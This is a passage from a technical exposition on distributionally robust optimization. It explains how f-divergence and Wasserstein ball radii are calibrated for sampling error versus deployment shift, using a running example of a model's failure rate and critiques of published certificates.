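This is the condition for a distribution to lie in an f-divergence ball of radius ρ/n, with f(t) = −2 log t + 2t − 2. Owen's interval therefore runs from the lowest to the highest mean over that ball, and its upper end is the DRO certificate.

When every loss is 0 or 1, R(μ) is the ordinary likelihood ratio for a failure rate. With ρ = 2.706, the ball contains every failure rate under which 200 failures in 10,000 requests are at least 26% (e^(−1.353)) as likely as under the observed rate of 2%. The highest such rate is 2.24%.

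The method needs no separate estimate of the variance, because the reweighting already reflects how far the losses spread. The interval also stays within the range of the observed losses, because its endpoints are weighted averages of them. A normal approximation can give a negative lower limit even when losses cannot be negative.

### Correct bounds from balls that miss the distribution

Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, uses this connection to explain how a certificate can be accurate even when its ball does not contain P_S. If P_S is continuous, the ball contains it with probability zero, but Owen's theorem still applies, so the interval of means has the intended coverage in large samples.

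The separation also appears when P_S has a finite number k of possible values and the ball can contain it. Such a distribution has k − 1 free probabilities, so the ball contains it with 95% probability when ρ is the 95% quantile of the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. An interval for a single mean needs only the quantile for one degree of freedom. With k = 20, these quantiles are 30.1 and 3.8, so the ball that contains the distribution allows for an error of about 5.5 standard errors in the mean, while the interval for the mean needs only 1.96.

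Lam tested both sizes of ball on a newsvendor problem with a fixed order of 30 units and 30 observations of demand. Demand followed an exponential distribution with mean 20, rounded to one of k values between 0 and 50. Lam repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each k and counted how often the interval of expected losses over the ball contained the true expected loss. In the table, the margins and the last column are large-sample calculations.

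| Possible values of demand | Margin of the ball built to contain the distribution, in standard errors | How often its interval contained the true mean | Chance that the smaller ball contains the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 99.6% | 57% |
| 10 | 4.1 | 100.0% | 8% |
| 15 | 4.9 | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 5.5 | 100.0% | about 0.01% |

The smaller ball's interval contained the true mean in about 94% to 95% of the repetitions at every k, much like the textbook interval based on the normal distribution. The larger ball met its design guarantee, but its interval was far too wide for an analyst who wanted a 95% interval. A finer grid of demand values widened it further.

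With continuous demand, the smaller ball was a little too small in short samples. Its interval contained the true mean 91.9% of the time with 20 observations, 92.8% with 30, 94.5% with 50 and 94.4% with 80. The normal interval contained it 96.1% of the time with 20 observations and 96.4% with 30. Each percentage has a margin of error of more than one point, but the smaller ball's shortfall at 20 observations exceeds it. The guarantee holds only in the limit as n grows, and these results give some idea of how large n must be in a mild problem.

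The smaller ball, unlike one built to contain P_S, is calibrated for only one expected loss. An analyst who compares many decisions therefore needs a larger ρ for all of their certificates to hold simultaneously. Lam obtains this ρ from the maximum, over all decisions, of a random process that has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom at each decision.

When the decision is a single number, such as an order quantity, Lam gives an approximation for the probability that this largest value exceeds u:

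Pr[χ² ≥ u] + (T/π) × e^(−u/2).

T measures how much the pattern of losses changes across the range of decisions. It is small if the losses of all the decisions rise and fall together. Setting the expression equal to 5% with T = 3 gives ρ of about 6.4, so the two-sided margin rises from 1.96 to 2.5 standard errors. That is less than half the 5.5 standard errors needed to contain a distribution on 20 values. As with the smaller Wasserstein radii, a new loss function requires a new calculation.

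### Dependent data

Every calibration above assumes independent draws. Duchi and colleagues show that the worst mean is still close to the variance formula, z̄ + √(ρs²/n), when the data come from a stationary sequence (one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time) with stable long-run averages. But s/√n is no longer the right standard error, so the usual ρ gives the wrong coverage.

For a Markov chain that forgets its past quickly enough, they show that the coverage of the two-sided interval approaches

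Pr[χ² ≤ ρ × Var/σ²],

where Var is the variance of a single loss under the best decision, and σ² adds to it twice the sum of the covariances between that loss and all later ones. Suppose that the correlation between the losses on consecutive cases is 0.5 and halves with each further step. Then σ² is three times Var. A nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 74% of the time, and a nominal 95% upper bound holds 83% of the time.

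If the company's test requests arrived in sessions with this pattern of correlation, the standard error of the failure rate would be 0.24 percentage points instead of 0.14, and the correct bound would be 2.40% instead of 2.23%. Negative correlation makes the usual bound too cautious.

One remedy is to estimate σ² and enlarge ρ by the factor σ²/Var. Duchi and colleagues also propose a method that avoids estimating σ². The analyst divides the sequence into a fixed number m of consecutive blocks and computes a certificate on each. The upper bound is the average of these certificates, minus the variance margin, plus a multiple of the spread between blocks. The multiple comes from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The spread between blocks reflects the correlation within them, so the bound has the right coverage in the limit. The bound applies to the chain's long-run distribution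 and assumes that the chain continues to follow the same rules.

### Penalizing variance

The link between small balls and confidence bounds suggests a way to train models. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, start from the observation that the most common bound in learning theory, Hoeffding's inequality, has the same margin for every model. For losses between 0 and 1, that margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the allowed probability of error. They prove a bound whose margin depends on the observed variance V (computed with n − 1 in place of n). With probability at least 1 − δ,

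expected loss ≤ z̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

This bound holds for every sample size of at least 2, without relying on the central limit theorem. For 2% failures in 10,000 requests and δ = 5%, it gives 2.47%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.22%. The 2.23% certificate is lower than both, but its 95% confidence level is approximate.

Maurer and Pontil then propose choosing the model with the lowest z̄ + c√(V/n), for some constant c. They bound its excess loss, the expected loss of the chosen model minus that of the best one, in terms of the variance of a best model. If some best model has zero variance, the excess loss shrinks as 1/n, and they give an example of this kind in which the excess loss of ERM cannot shrink faster than 1/√n. These results are their response to an objection they raise themselves, that if two models have the same average loss on the data, there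 is no reason to reject the one with the higher variance, since it is as likely to be better than it looks as worse.

An example from Duchi and Namkoong shows how this happens. An outcome x is 1 or −1 with equal probability and 0 with a small probability δ. The task is to choose a number θ between −1 and 1, and the loss is |θ − x| − |x|. The best choice is θ = 0, which has zero loss for every x. If slightly more than half of the sample equals 1, ERM chooses θ = 1, whose average loss on the sample is lower by an amount of order 1/√n. But the losses at θ = 1 are either −1 or 1, so that choice carries a variance penalty of about √(ρ/n), and a large enough ρ cancels the accidental advantage.

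With δ = 1/√n and n ≥ 20, ERM's excess loss is at least 1/√n with probability at least 8.8%. Duchi and Namkoong bound the excess loss of the robust choice by 45 log n/n, with probability at least 1 − 4/n. They call the example contrived. The constant in the robust bound is large, so the bound falls below 1/√n only when n exceeds about 330,000, although the robust choice may do better than its bound at smaller n.

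Maurer and Pontil's penalized problem can have many local minima, because the standard deviation of the loss may not be convex in the model's parameters even when the loss is. The DRO certificate is convex whenever the loss is, because the average loss is convex for each fixed set of weights and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Minimizing the certificate for a chi-square ball therefore applies nearly the same penalty in a form that standard methods can solve. Duchi and Namkoong use gradient descent, in which each step finds the worst-case weights and then averages the gradients of the individual losses with those weights.

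They also prove a guarantee for the trained model at finite n. For a linear model with d parameters and a bounded loss, ρ must be of order d log n, and the analyst must add a term of order ρ/n to the certificate, because the data are used to select from so many models. In a simulation with 50 parameters, they set ρ by a rule of this kind for 95% confidence, and the bound held in every repetition.

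Their experiments on real data used balls much larger than a confidence bound for a single mean requires. One task was to predict whether an HIV enzyme would cut a given protein fragment. The dataset had 6,590 examples, of which 1,360 were positive. The table gives test errors for models trained by ERM and DRO, with ρ in Duchi and Namkoong's scaling.

| Training method | All examples | Rare positive class | Common negative class | Average logistic loss |
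|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% | 0.171 |
| DRO, ρ = 100 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% | 0.176 |
| DRO, ρ = 10,000 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% | 0.303 |

The larger ball cut the error on the rare class by about four percentage points and barely changed the error on the common class. It also made the average logistic loss, which ERM minimizes, much worse, and Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain why classification still improved. On 804,414 Reuters news articles, a large ρ raised recall for economics articles from 67.6% to 76.8% and lowered precision from 89.0% to 86.6%. A ρ of 10,000 in their scaling is about 7,400 times the 2.706 that gives a 95% upper bound. Gains with so large a ρ come from the heavy weight on hard cases, so they are weak evidence about the value of a radius calibrated for sampling error.

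### Lam's impossibility theorem

In ordinary large-sample problems, the calibrated radius makes the decision slightly worse. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) compares methods by their optimality gap, the expected loss of the chosen decision minus that of the best decision, both under P_S. For smooth problems of fixed dimension, its theorem covers any method that adds an adjustment to ERM that shrinks to zero as n grows. These methods include DRO with f-divergence balls, DRO with order-1 Wasserstein balls when the loss is convex in the data, and ordinary penalties on large coefficients.

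The argument is easiest to follow when the decision is a single number. Near the best decision, the expected loss is roughly a parabola, so the optimality gap is ½H × (distance from the best decision)², where H is the curvature. ERM misses the best decision by Y/√n, where Y is approximately normal with mean zero. DRO pulls the decision a further distance b in a direction that depends on P_S but not on the accidents of the sample. Its optimality gap is about

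½H(Y/√n + b)².

If b shrinks faster than 1/√n, the pull makes no difference in the limit. If b shrinks more slowly, the pull dominates and DRO is clearly worse. In the remaining case b = a/√n, and n times the gap is

½HY² + ½Ha² + HaY.

The first term is the result for ERM. The second is positive, so it adds to the gap. The third is equally likely to raise or lower the gap, depending on the sign of Y, so it adds only variability. If a is half the standard deviation of Y, the expected gap is 25% larger than for ERM. Lam proves the general result in terms of second-order stochastic dominance. In the limit, the expected value of any increasing convex function of the gap is at least as high for the adjusted method as for ERM, so the adjustment offers no advantage to someone who cares about the average gap, even if they also dislike variability.

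A radius of ρ/n with fixed ρ falls in this last case because the pull is proportional to the square root of an f-divergence radius. The radius that gives the certificate its exact coverage therefore adds error of the same order as ERM's own. The pull is also proportional to the covariance between the loss and its gradient at the best decision, and where that covariance is zero, the theorem does not establish which method is better. Duchi and Namkoong found such a case in linear regression with normal noise, where the robust estimate is as efficient as least squares in the limit.

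Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, can reduce the mean squared error of least squares. This may seem to contradict the theorem, but Lam explains that a well-chosen ridge penalty lowers the expected gap by an amount of order 1/n², while the gap itself is of order 1/n, so the gain becomes negligible relative to the gap as n grows.

Lam accepts that DRO has other uses. One is to provide a certificate, a reliable upper bound on expected loss, which someone responsible for a high-stakes system may want more than a slightly better decision. The theorem concerns only the quality of the decision. However, DRO adds little to the certificate when the decision is already fixed. The company in the running example can compute its 2.23% from the textbook formula. DRO's advantage is that it can search for a decision with a low upper bound while keeping the search convex.

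Small samples are another reason to depart from ERM. Lam points to inventory problems in which a method called operational statistics beats ERM at every sample size and for every value of the unknown parameter. When a model has many parameters relative to the data, penalties on the coefficients can help a great deal, and some Wasserstein balls are equivalent to such penalties. Neither fact shows that a calibrated f-divergence ball will help in a particular small sample. The ball's calibration is also least accurate in small samples, with coverage of 91.9% at 20 observations.

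The theorem also does not cover some problems that are not smooth. The choice between −1 and 1 above has a loss with a kink, and its distribution changes with n, because δ = 1/√n. For any fixed δ, the probability that ERM finds the right answer quickly approaches 1 as n grows. Duchi and Namkoong designed their simulation with 50 parameters to favour DRO. Its loss was smooth, but the variance was zero at the best decision, so the standard deviation had a kink there. With 100 observations and a moderate noise level, the average optimality gap was 0.042 for ERM and 0.008 for DRO.

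Gotoh, Kim and Lim offer a different defence. They show that a small amount of robustness lowers the variance of the loss from case to case in proportion to its size, but raises the average loss only in proportion to the square of its size, which looks like a good trade when the amount is small. Lam replies that any dislike of variable losses belongs in the loss function from the start, and that the variance matters little to someone who will average the losses over many future cases. The defence is stronger for a newsvendor whom one very bad day could ruin than for a company that handles millions of requests.

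The theorem also assumes that the decision is evaluated under P_S, the distribution that produced the data. If the decision will be used under a different distribution P_T, ERM still converges to the best decision for P_S, and its optimality gap under P_T need not shrink.

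## Why covering the training distribution does not cover change

A sampling radius comes with a confidence level, and it is tempting to carry that confidence over from the training distribution to deployment. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The certificate bounds the expected loss under every distribution in the ball.
2. The ball contains the training distribution P_S with 95% confidence.
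3. The deployment distribution P_T will be close to P_S.
4. So the certificate holds in deployment, with about 95% confidence.

The first statement is true by definition, and a concentration inequality can establish the second. Together they imply that the certificate holds for P_S. Any conclusion about deployment depends on the word "close", which does not specify a distance.

The ball is centred at the data, and P_S can lie anywhere inside it, including at the edge, so even a small change can put P_T outside. Suppose a newsvendor's radius is 1 copy and P_S lies 0.9 copies from the records because true demand is higher than the records show. If demand then rises by 0.3 copies on average, P_T can lie 1.2 copies from the records, which is outside the ball, although the change was less than a third of the radius. P_T is certain to stay inside only if its distance from P_S is no more than the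 gap between P_S and the edge. The analyst cannot compute that gap without knowing P_S, and the 95% guarantee implies only that the gap is probably not negative.

The radius also makes no allowance for change, because neither the concentration formula nor the chi-square formula has an input for what happens after release. If two companies have identical test data, each formula gives them the same radius, even if one releases its model next week to the users who supplied the data and the other releases its model in three years in another country.

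The second statement is usually false for the small f-divergence balls of the previous section. When a ball does not contain P_S, we cannot conclude that it contains P_T just because P_T is close to P_S.

### The change of mix in the running example

The company's chi-square certificate was 2.23%, and after release the share of hard requests rose from 5% to 15%. The ratios of new to old probability are 3 for hard requests and 0.895 for easy ones, so the chi-square divergence between the two mixes is

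0.05 × (3 − 1)² + 0.95 × (0.895 − 1)² = 0.2000 + 0.0105 = 0.2105.

The shift is about 780 times the sampling radius of 0.00027, so the deployment distribution lies outside the ball. The failure rate in deployment is 4%, well above the certified bound.

The factor of 780 exaggerates the mismatch a little, because the chi-square divergence grows with the square of the change. Measured by the share of hard requests, the shift is about 28 times as large as the ball allows. But the divergence of 0.2105 reflects only the change in the proportions of the two kinds of request. If the requests within each kind also changed, including those changes could raise the divergence but not lower it.

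More testing makes matters worse in one respect. The table shows what happens with smaller and larger tests, assuming the company observes the true failure rates in each.

| Test requests | Radius | Certificate | Largest share of hard requests inside the ball | Largest share at which the bound still holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.027 | 4.30% | 8.6% | 16.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.00027 | 2.23% | 5.36% | 6.15% |
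| 1,000,000 | 0.0000027 | 2.02% | 5.04% | 5.12% |

With a million requests, the bound tightens to 2.02% but the shift is unchanged, and a rise in the share of hard requests from 5% to 5.2% is now enough to break the certificate. With only 100 requests, the 4.30% bound would have held after the actual change to 15%, even though the new mix lies outside that ball too. It would have held only because the company had tested so little that the bound was loose. (The first row is rough because two failures are too few for the normal approximation.)

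The last column is also generous, because it treats the observed rates as exact. A true failure rate of 2.2% under P_S would not be surprising after a test result of 2.0%. The 2.23% certificate would still be correct for P_S, but sampling error would have used up most of its margin, and a rise of about 0.15 percentage points in the share of hard requests would break it.

Li and colleagues prove a bound for ERM that keeps the two sources of error apart. They assume that cases lie in a bounded region and that the loss is bounded and has slope at most L for every decision. Let J_S and J_T be the lowest expected losses that any decision can achieve under P_S and P_T. With high probability, the excess loss of ERM's decision under P_T, compared with the best decision for P_T, is at most

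L × W(P_S, P_T) + (J_S − J_T) + a statistical error of order 1/√n.

Only the last term depends on the sample size. An infinite sample would leave the other two untouched.

### Guo's experiments with shifted problems

Guo tested what happens to coverage when new problems differ from those used to set the radius. Each simulated problem came with side information. One method used a neural network to predict the distribution from that information and centred the ball on the prediction. Another ignored the side information and centred the ball on the empirical distribution. Both set the radius with the conformal correction, aiming for 95% coverage. A third method was the same as the first but added a safety margin to the radius.

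Guo tested the methods on 1,000 new problems in each of four conditions. In the interpolation condition, the side information fell within the range of the training data. It fell below that range in the second condition and above it in the third. In the fourth, Guo deliberately violated the prediction model's assumptions. The table gives the percentage of balls that contained the true distribution.

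| New problems | Network centre | Network centre, safety margin | Empirical centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 94.7% | 99.1% | 95.3% |
| Unseen low region | 91.0% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| Unseen high region | 76.2% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| Misspecified model | 19.4% | 33.2% | 68.9% |
| All problems | 70.3% | 81.4% | 88.8% |

The experiment tests the same kind of inference as the formula from Fournier and Guillin, but not the formula itself, because its radii are calibrated differently and are not concentration radii. Under interpolation, where the new problems resembled the calibration problems, the coverage of the network's ball was within a third of a percentage point of its target. With the same procedure, coverage was 76.2% in the unseen high region and 19.4% under misspecification.

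The empirical centre kept its coverage in both unseen regions because it does not use the side information, so it has no fitted relationship to extrapolate wrongly. Some shifts therefore do no harm to some balls, but the 95% coverage obtained in calibration did not indicate which shifts would harm which balls. The safety margin was large enough to restore coverage in the unseen regions but far too small under misspecification.

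All of these rates, like Guo's portfolio results, use a numerical approximation of the Wasserstein distance. An error in the approximation could change any of them by some percentage points, but it seems unlikely to explain a drop from 94.7% to 19.4%.

A second experiment simulated one process for 1,500 steps, with an abrupt change and gradual ones. A ball with a fixed conformal radius covered the true distribution at 890 of the steps (59.3%), and its coverage never recovered after the abrupt change. A method that continually adjusts the radius covered it at 1,423 steps (94.9%) and returned to its target coverage 123 observations after the abrupt change. Another method, which gives recent data exponentially more weight, covered it at 94.7% of steps and took 292 observations to recover. Both adaptive methods widened the ball after the abrupt change and narrowed it once conditions settled.

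The percentages describe the whole run, including the steps before the change, so the fixed radius probably covered less than 59.3% of the later steps. They also come from a single trajectory, so they are more an illustration than an estimate. The results differ because the adaptive methods received observations from the new regime, which a company setting a radius before release does not have.

### How one vocabulary came to serve two purposes

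Blanchet and colleagues present DRO as a hedge against a change of environment that comes after the decision. They base this description on when different errors occur. Data contamination happens before the decision, so the statistician moves last and can try to undo it by searching for the most favourable plausible distribution. Overfitting and distribution shift both appear after the decision, when it is applied to new cases. The adversary then moves last, and the natural response is to prepare for the worst case.

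This order of moves explains why one optimization problem can address both overfitting and shift. It does not give them a common size.

In the confidence-bound tradition, distributional uncertainty has a narrower meaning. *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (2022) defines it as the gap between the empirical distribution and the true distribution behind the sample, which scarce data can cause. As n grows, ERM's average training loss approaches the expected loss of its decision, and the paper concludes that plain ERM is the best choice once the sample is large enough. This advice is reasonable if the true distribution behind the sample is also the one in deployment, but a large sample does not remove the risk from deployment shift.

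The same paper also applies the term "distributional uncertainty" to models derived from physical laws, where the discrepancy comes from wrong assumptions. Drawing more observations from such a model does not correct those assumptions, so the term covers both errors that more data will correct and errors that it may not.

"Out-of-sample" is similarly ambiguous. Blanchet and colleagues note that people who discuss overfitting usually use it to mean new cases from the distribution that generated the data. In discussions of shift, it means cases from a different distribution. A promise of good out-of-sample performance can therefore be a claim about P_S or about P_T.

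Most of the theory concerns performance under P_S. Li and colleagues observe that most DRO performance bounds require the radius to vanish as n grows, which makes DRO a tool against overfitting rather than against a sizable shift. Earlier bounds also get worse as the radius increases. This is expected when performance is measured under P_S, because enlarging the ball beyond what sampling error requires then has only a downside. If a paper introduces DRO with examples of shift but takes the radius from this theory, the radius is chosen for performance under P_S rather than P_T, even though the optimization problem has the same form.

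### Where published work slides from one to the other

The clearest case concerns fairness audits. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, propose a certificate for group fairness, which compares how often a classifier gives a favourable decision, or makes an error, in different groups of people. They compute the largest disparity over a Wasserstein ball around the data. Their main finite-sample theorem carries the words "under Distribution Shift" in its heading, and the text introduces it as a guarantee for the unknown deployment distribution. The inequality itself is

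worst disparity over the ball around P_n ≥ disparity under P,

where P is the population from which the sample came. In the terms used here, P is P_S. Besides a minimum sample size, the theorem requires the radius to exceed α/√n, where the constant α depends on the confidence level and on the dimension and size of the classifier's parameter space. No quantity in that condition measures a shift, so α/√n is a sampling radius.

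Their main test of the certificate has the same limitation. They drew 1,000 cases from a dataset of home-equity credit applications, trained a classifier, and computed the worst disparity within a radius of 0.01. They did this 10,000 times. The worst-case figure was usually above the disparity on the full dataset, as the theorem predicts. But the samples came from that same dataset, so the experiment shows protection only against sampling error.

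The ball's definition also excludes a class of shifts. Ehyaei and colleagues assign an infinite cost to changing a person's group or true label, because they trust those records. They prove that every distribution in the ball therefore has the same proportions of groups and labels as its centre. If one group's share of applicants doubles, the new distribution is outside the ball at every radius. The company's change of mix would also be outside it if "hard" and "easy" were recorded groups.

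The paper does state the correct condition elsewhere. Its introduction assumes that the shifted distribution lies within a distance δ of the population, and a remark after a later proposition recommends the radius δ + α/√n, where δ allows for shift and α/√n allows for sampling error. However, the inequality just above that remark runs in the other direction, bounding the worst case around the data by the worst case over a larger ball around the population. The paper also gives no way to find δ, and a reader who stops at the theorem's heading would not know that one is needed.

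A milder version of this problem appears in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson, 2026), which trains simple rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as which power generators to run or which employees to assign to a shift. The rules must satisfy each operating constraint with a prescribed probability under every distribution in a Wasserstein ball. The ball is meant to account for both sampling error and possible shifts between training and testing, and the paper treats its radius as a tuning parameter. The radius therefore has to cover both errors, and its value does not show how much it allows for each.

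Pourahmadi and colleagues do go on to state correctly that the rule is protected whenever the true test distribution belongs to the ball. Their abstract reports a cost reduction of up to 76.5% under shift, but this does not show that the ball was large enough. The reduction is relative to a method that learns to imitate precomputed optimal decisions. The new method differs from that one in how it trains the rule as well as in its use of a ball, so the reduction does not measure what the ball contributed.

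Even the review by Blanchet and colleagues can lead readers into this mistake. In the introduction, they describe a bound that holds with high probability in deployment and say that the ambiguity set captures differences between the data and the out-of-sample distribution, including environment shifts. Random sampling can justify the high probability, but it does not give a probability for the shift. Their later discussion of the radius does separate sampling error from shift.

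None of these works states the four-step argument in full. Readers assemble it from a heading about shift, a theorem about P_S and a tuned or assumed radius. Li and colleagues make this less likely by warning at the start that a small radius may leave P_T outside the set and by measuring performance under P_T throughout. Guo is also careful, and lists a match between calibration assumptions and deployment among the conditions that make learned balls most worth using.

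### Can a sampling radius protect against shift anyway?

A sampling ball does contain some shifted distributions, and the certificate holds for all of them, regardless of why the analyst chose the radius. In the running example, the ball around 10,000 requests covers any change in the mix up to 5.36% hard requests.

For a loss with a limited slope, the protection also fades gradually beyond the edge. Let D be the distance from P_T to the nearest distribution in the ball. Moving from that distribution to P_T raises the expected loss by at most L × D, so

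expected loss under P_T ≤ certificate + L × D.

For the newsvendor who orders 15 copies, the radius is 1 copy and the certificate is 3.5 copies. If demand rises by 3 copies every day, P_T is 3 copies from the records and 2 from the ball, so the expected shortfall is at most 5.5 copies. The actual expected shortfall is 4 copies, which exceeds the certificate but stays within this bound. To use the inequality in advance, the newsvendor must know enough about the size of the shift to put a limit on D. The inequality also requires a finite L, which a failure rate may not have.

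Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the quality of the decision. The shift term in their bound for ERM is L times the distance from P_S to P_T. In their bound for DRO, it is L times the distance from P_T to a ball of radius r around P_S. If P_T is outside the ball, the DRO term is smaller by L × r, because a mixture of P_S and P_T at distance r from P_S is at distance W(P_S, P_T) − r from P_T. This reduction comes with a robustness penalty, which is the amount by which the worst-case expected loss over the ball exceeds the expected loss, for the decision that is best under P_S.

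By the slope argument, the penalty is at most r times the steepest slope of that decision's loss. The bound therefore improves most when the best decision in training is much less sensitive than the most sensitive decision available. In the newsvendor problem, every order's loss has the same steepest slope, so the penalty can cancel the whole saving. The saving never exceeds L × r, so a radius that shrinks with more data provides less protection.

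The case for the sampling radius is stronger in high dimensions. Ignoring constants, the concentration radius for 10,000 requests described by ten numbers was 0.40. The company's shift changes a tenth of all requests from easy to hard, so its Wasserstein distance is a tenth of the distance between the distributions of easy and hard requests. If that distance is 2, the shift is 0.2. The formula's ball is also larger than sampling error requires, so it may well have room for a shift of this size. That room would remain even with a million requests, because the radius would still be about 0.25.

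But with this radius, the certificate guarantees only that the model fails on at most 42% of requests. That holds in deployment, where the model fails on 4%, but it would also hold if the model failed on 40%. Recent theory supports smaller radii, of order 1/√n. For 10,000 requests that is about 0.01, again ignoring constants, or a twentieth of the shift. Any protection against change that the old radius gave came from looseness in the mathematics, so each improvement in the theory removes some of it.

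There is also a defence that does not depend on P_T being in the ball. DRO often amounts to adding a penalty to ERM, and the penalty may produce a sturdier model. Blanchet and colleagues collect several exact results of this kind. In linear regression with squared error, if only the features can move and the cost of a move is its squared length, the worst-case loss is

(√(average squared error) + √δ × size of the coefficient vector)²,

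where δ is the radius. Minimizing it gives a known method, the square-root LASSO, when the analyst measures the coefficient vector by the sum of its absolute values. A model with smaller coefficients reacts less when its inputs move, whether the movement is an accident of sampling or a lasting change. That benefit can extend to shifts far outside the ball.

This is a good reason to consider a penalty, but it does not support the certificate, whose 95% still refers to P_S. The benefit also depends on the kind of change. The regression result assigns an infinite cost to moving the outcome, so the ball contains no distribution in which the outcomes become more or less common. In the running example, the worst distribution in the chi-square ball gives each failure only 11.5% more weight, while the shift triples the weight of every hard request. The company has also already fixed its model, so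 a penalty can no longer improve its training.

Sometimes the decision does not change at all. Li and colleagues give an example in which the decision x is a number between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and z always equals 1 in training. ERM chooses x = 1, which has zero loss. For a ball of radius r, the worst expected loss of x is

(1 − x) + rx = 1 − (1 − r)x,

because the loss is 1 − x at z = 1 and changes with slope x as z moves. For every r below 1, the minimum is still at x = 1.

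Suppose that z becomes 1.5 in deployment. Then x = 1 has a loss of 0.5, while x = 2/3 would have none. With a radius of 0.1, DRO chooses x = 1, as ERM does, and its certificate of 0.1 fails. With a radius of 0.9, the ball contains the new distribution and the certificate of 0.9 holds, but DRO still chooses x = 1. Once the radius exceeds 1, DRO switches to x = 0, which has a loss of 1 for every z, twice the loss of x = 1 under this shift.

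## Radii sized for deployment shift

In the last example, a radius of 0.9 brought the deployment distribution inside the ball, and the certificate held even though the decision was poor. A shift radius does this deliberately. The analyst assumes a limit Δ on the distance between P_S and P_T and makes the ball large enough to allow for it. The result is a conditional certificate:

if P_T lies within Δ of P_S, then with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the data, the expected loss under P_T is at most the certificate.

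The probability 1 − β accounts only for sampling error. Δ is an assumed limit on the size of the shift, with no probability attached. If the shift exceeds Δ, the statement gives no bound. Otherwise, the same 1 − β applies to all distributions within Δ simultaneously, so the analyst needs to know only the size of the shift, not its direction.

### Adding the shift to the sampling error

The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly:

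W(P_n, P_T) ≤ W(P_n, P_S) + W(P_S, P_T).

If P_T lies within Δ of P_S, and a ball of radius r contains P_S with 95% probability, then enlarging the radius to r + Δ ensures that the ball contains P_T with at least 95% probability. The newsvendor's records lay 0.9 copies from P_S, and demand then rose by 0.3 copies, so P_T could lie outside a ball of radius 1 but must lie inside one of radius 1.3. The larger radius raises the certificate for an order of 15 copies from 3.5 to 3.8.

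The same argument works with several data sets. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024), each source has its own limit on its distance from the target distribution, and the radius of its ball must be at least that limit plus a sampling radius. The probability that the target lies outside at least one ball is at most the sum of the probabilities that it lies outside each one. If each of two balls contains the target with at least 97.5% probability, their overlap contains it with at least 95% probability, and the overlap can be much smaller than either ball.

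When conditions drift, including old records can increase the total error. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) assumes a limit on the drift and centres the ball at a weighted empirical distribution, which can give recent data more weight. Suppose the demand distribution moves by at most 0.01 copies a day and the newsvendor weights the last n days equally. The average record is about n/2 days old, so drift adds at most about 0.005n copies of error, while the sampling error for the two-valued demand averages about 4/√n copies. The sum is smallest with 54 days of records, at about 0.8 copies. With 1,000 days, it is about 5.1 copies, nearly all of which comes from drift.

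The order-∞ Wasserstein distance, a stricter measure, gives an equally simple rule for prediction thresholds. It is the farthest any mass has to move, rather than the average distance. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a threshold that a new error should rarely exceed. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) assumes that the test distribution lies within η of the calibration distribution in this distance, and raises the threshold by η. Its DRO version also has separate terms for sampling error and shift.

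### Fixed Wasserstein radii without the dimension problem

The sum r + Δ has the same weakness as the sampling radius. In the example with ten numbers per request, r was about 0.40 and the change of mix was a shift of 0.2. A ball that covers both errors has radius 0.6 and certifies a failure rate of at most 62%.

For a fixed model, bounding the loss directly gives the company a much tighter guarantee. If the loss has slope at most L, the company can add L × Δ to an ordinary confidence bound for the expected loss under P_S. If the earlier margin of 1 between requests the model handles correctly and requests on which it fails holds for all possible requests, L can be set to 1. The bound is then 2.23% + 20%, or about 22%. The dimension no longer affects the bound, because the company estimates only one average from data.

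A bound for a trained model must cover all candidate decisions at once. In *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, Lee and Raginsky (2017) keep the radius fixed as the sample grows and judge a decision by its worst expected loss over a ball around P_S. They assume that cases lie in a bounded region and that every loss is bounded and has slope at most L. With high probability, the worst-case loss of the DRO decision then exceeds the lowest achievable worst-case loss by at most an amount of order 1/√n. For the order-1 distance, the bound does not depend on the radius, so guarding against a larger shift does not require more data. For higher orders, one term of the bound grows as the radius shrinks.

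They also limit how loose a certificate can be. Any two distributions in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so the worst-case loss exceeds the expected loss under any distribution in the ball by at most 2Lr. The newsvendor's certified loss of 3.8 copies is therefore at most 2.6 copies too high.

Those results concern the ball around P_S, which the analyst cannot see. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, prove a guarantee for the certificate computed from the data. They use the order-2 distance, with a factor of ½ on the squared distance. For a ball of radius r around P_n, the certificate is, with high probability, an upper bound on the expected loss under every distribution Q with

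W₂(P_S, Q)² ≤ r(r − r_n),

where r_n is of order 1/√n. The bound holds for all the losses in the class at once. To cover a shift of size Δ, the analyst sets r(r − r_n) = Δ² and solves for the radius:

r = r_n/2 + √(Δ² + r_n²/4).

This is at most r_n + Δ. With r_n = 0.01 and Δ = 0.2, it is 0.205. The ball need not contain P_T or even P_S.

The theorem also caps the radius at roughly half of what Azizian and colleagues call the critical radius. At the critical radius, the adversary can move every case to the worst possible one for at least one of the losses, so the certificate for that loss is its maximum. The newsvendor whose demand cannot exceed 21 copies shows the same effect with the order-1 distance. Moving every day's demand to 21 takes an average change of 6 copies, so for any radius of 6 or more the certificate is a shortfall of 6 copies, regardless of the recorded demand.

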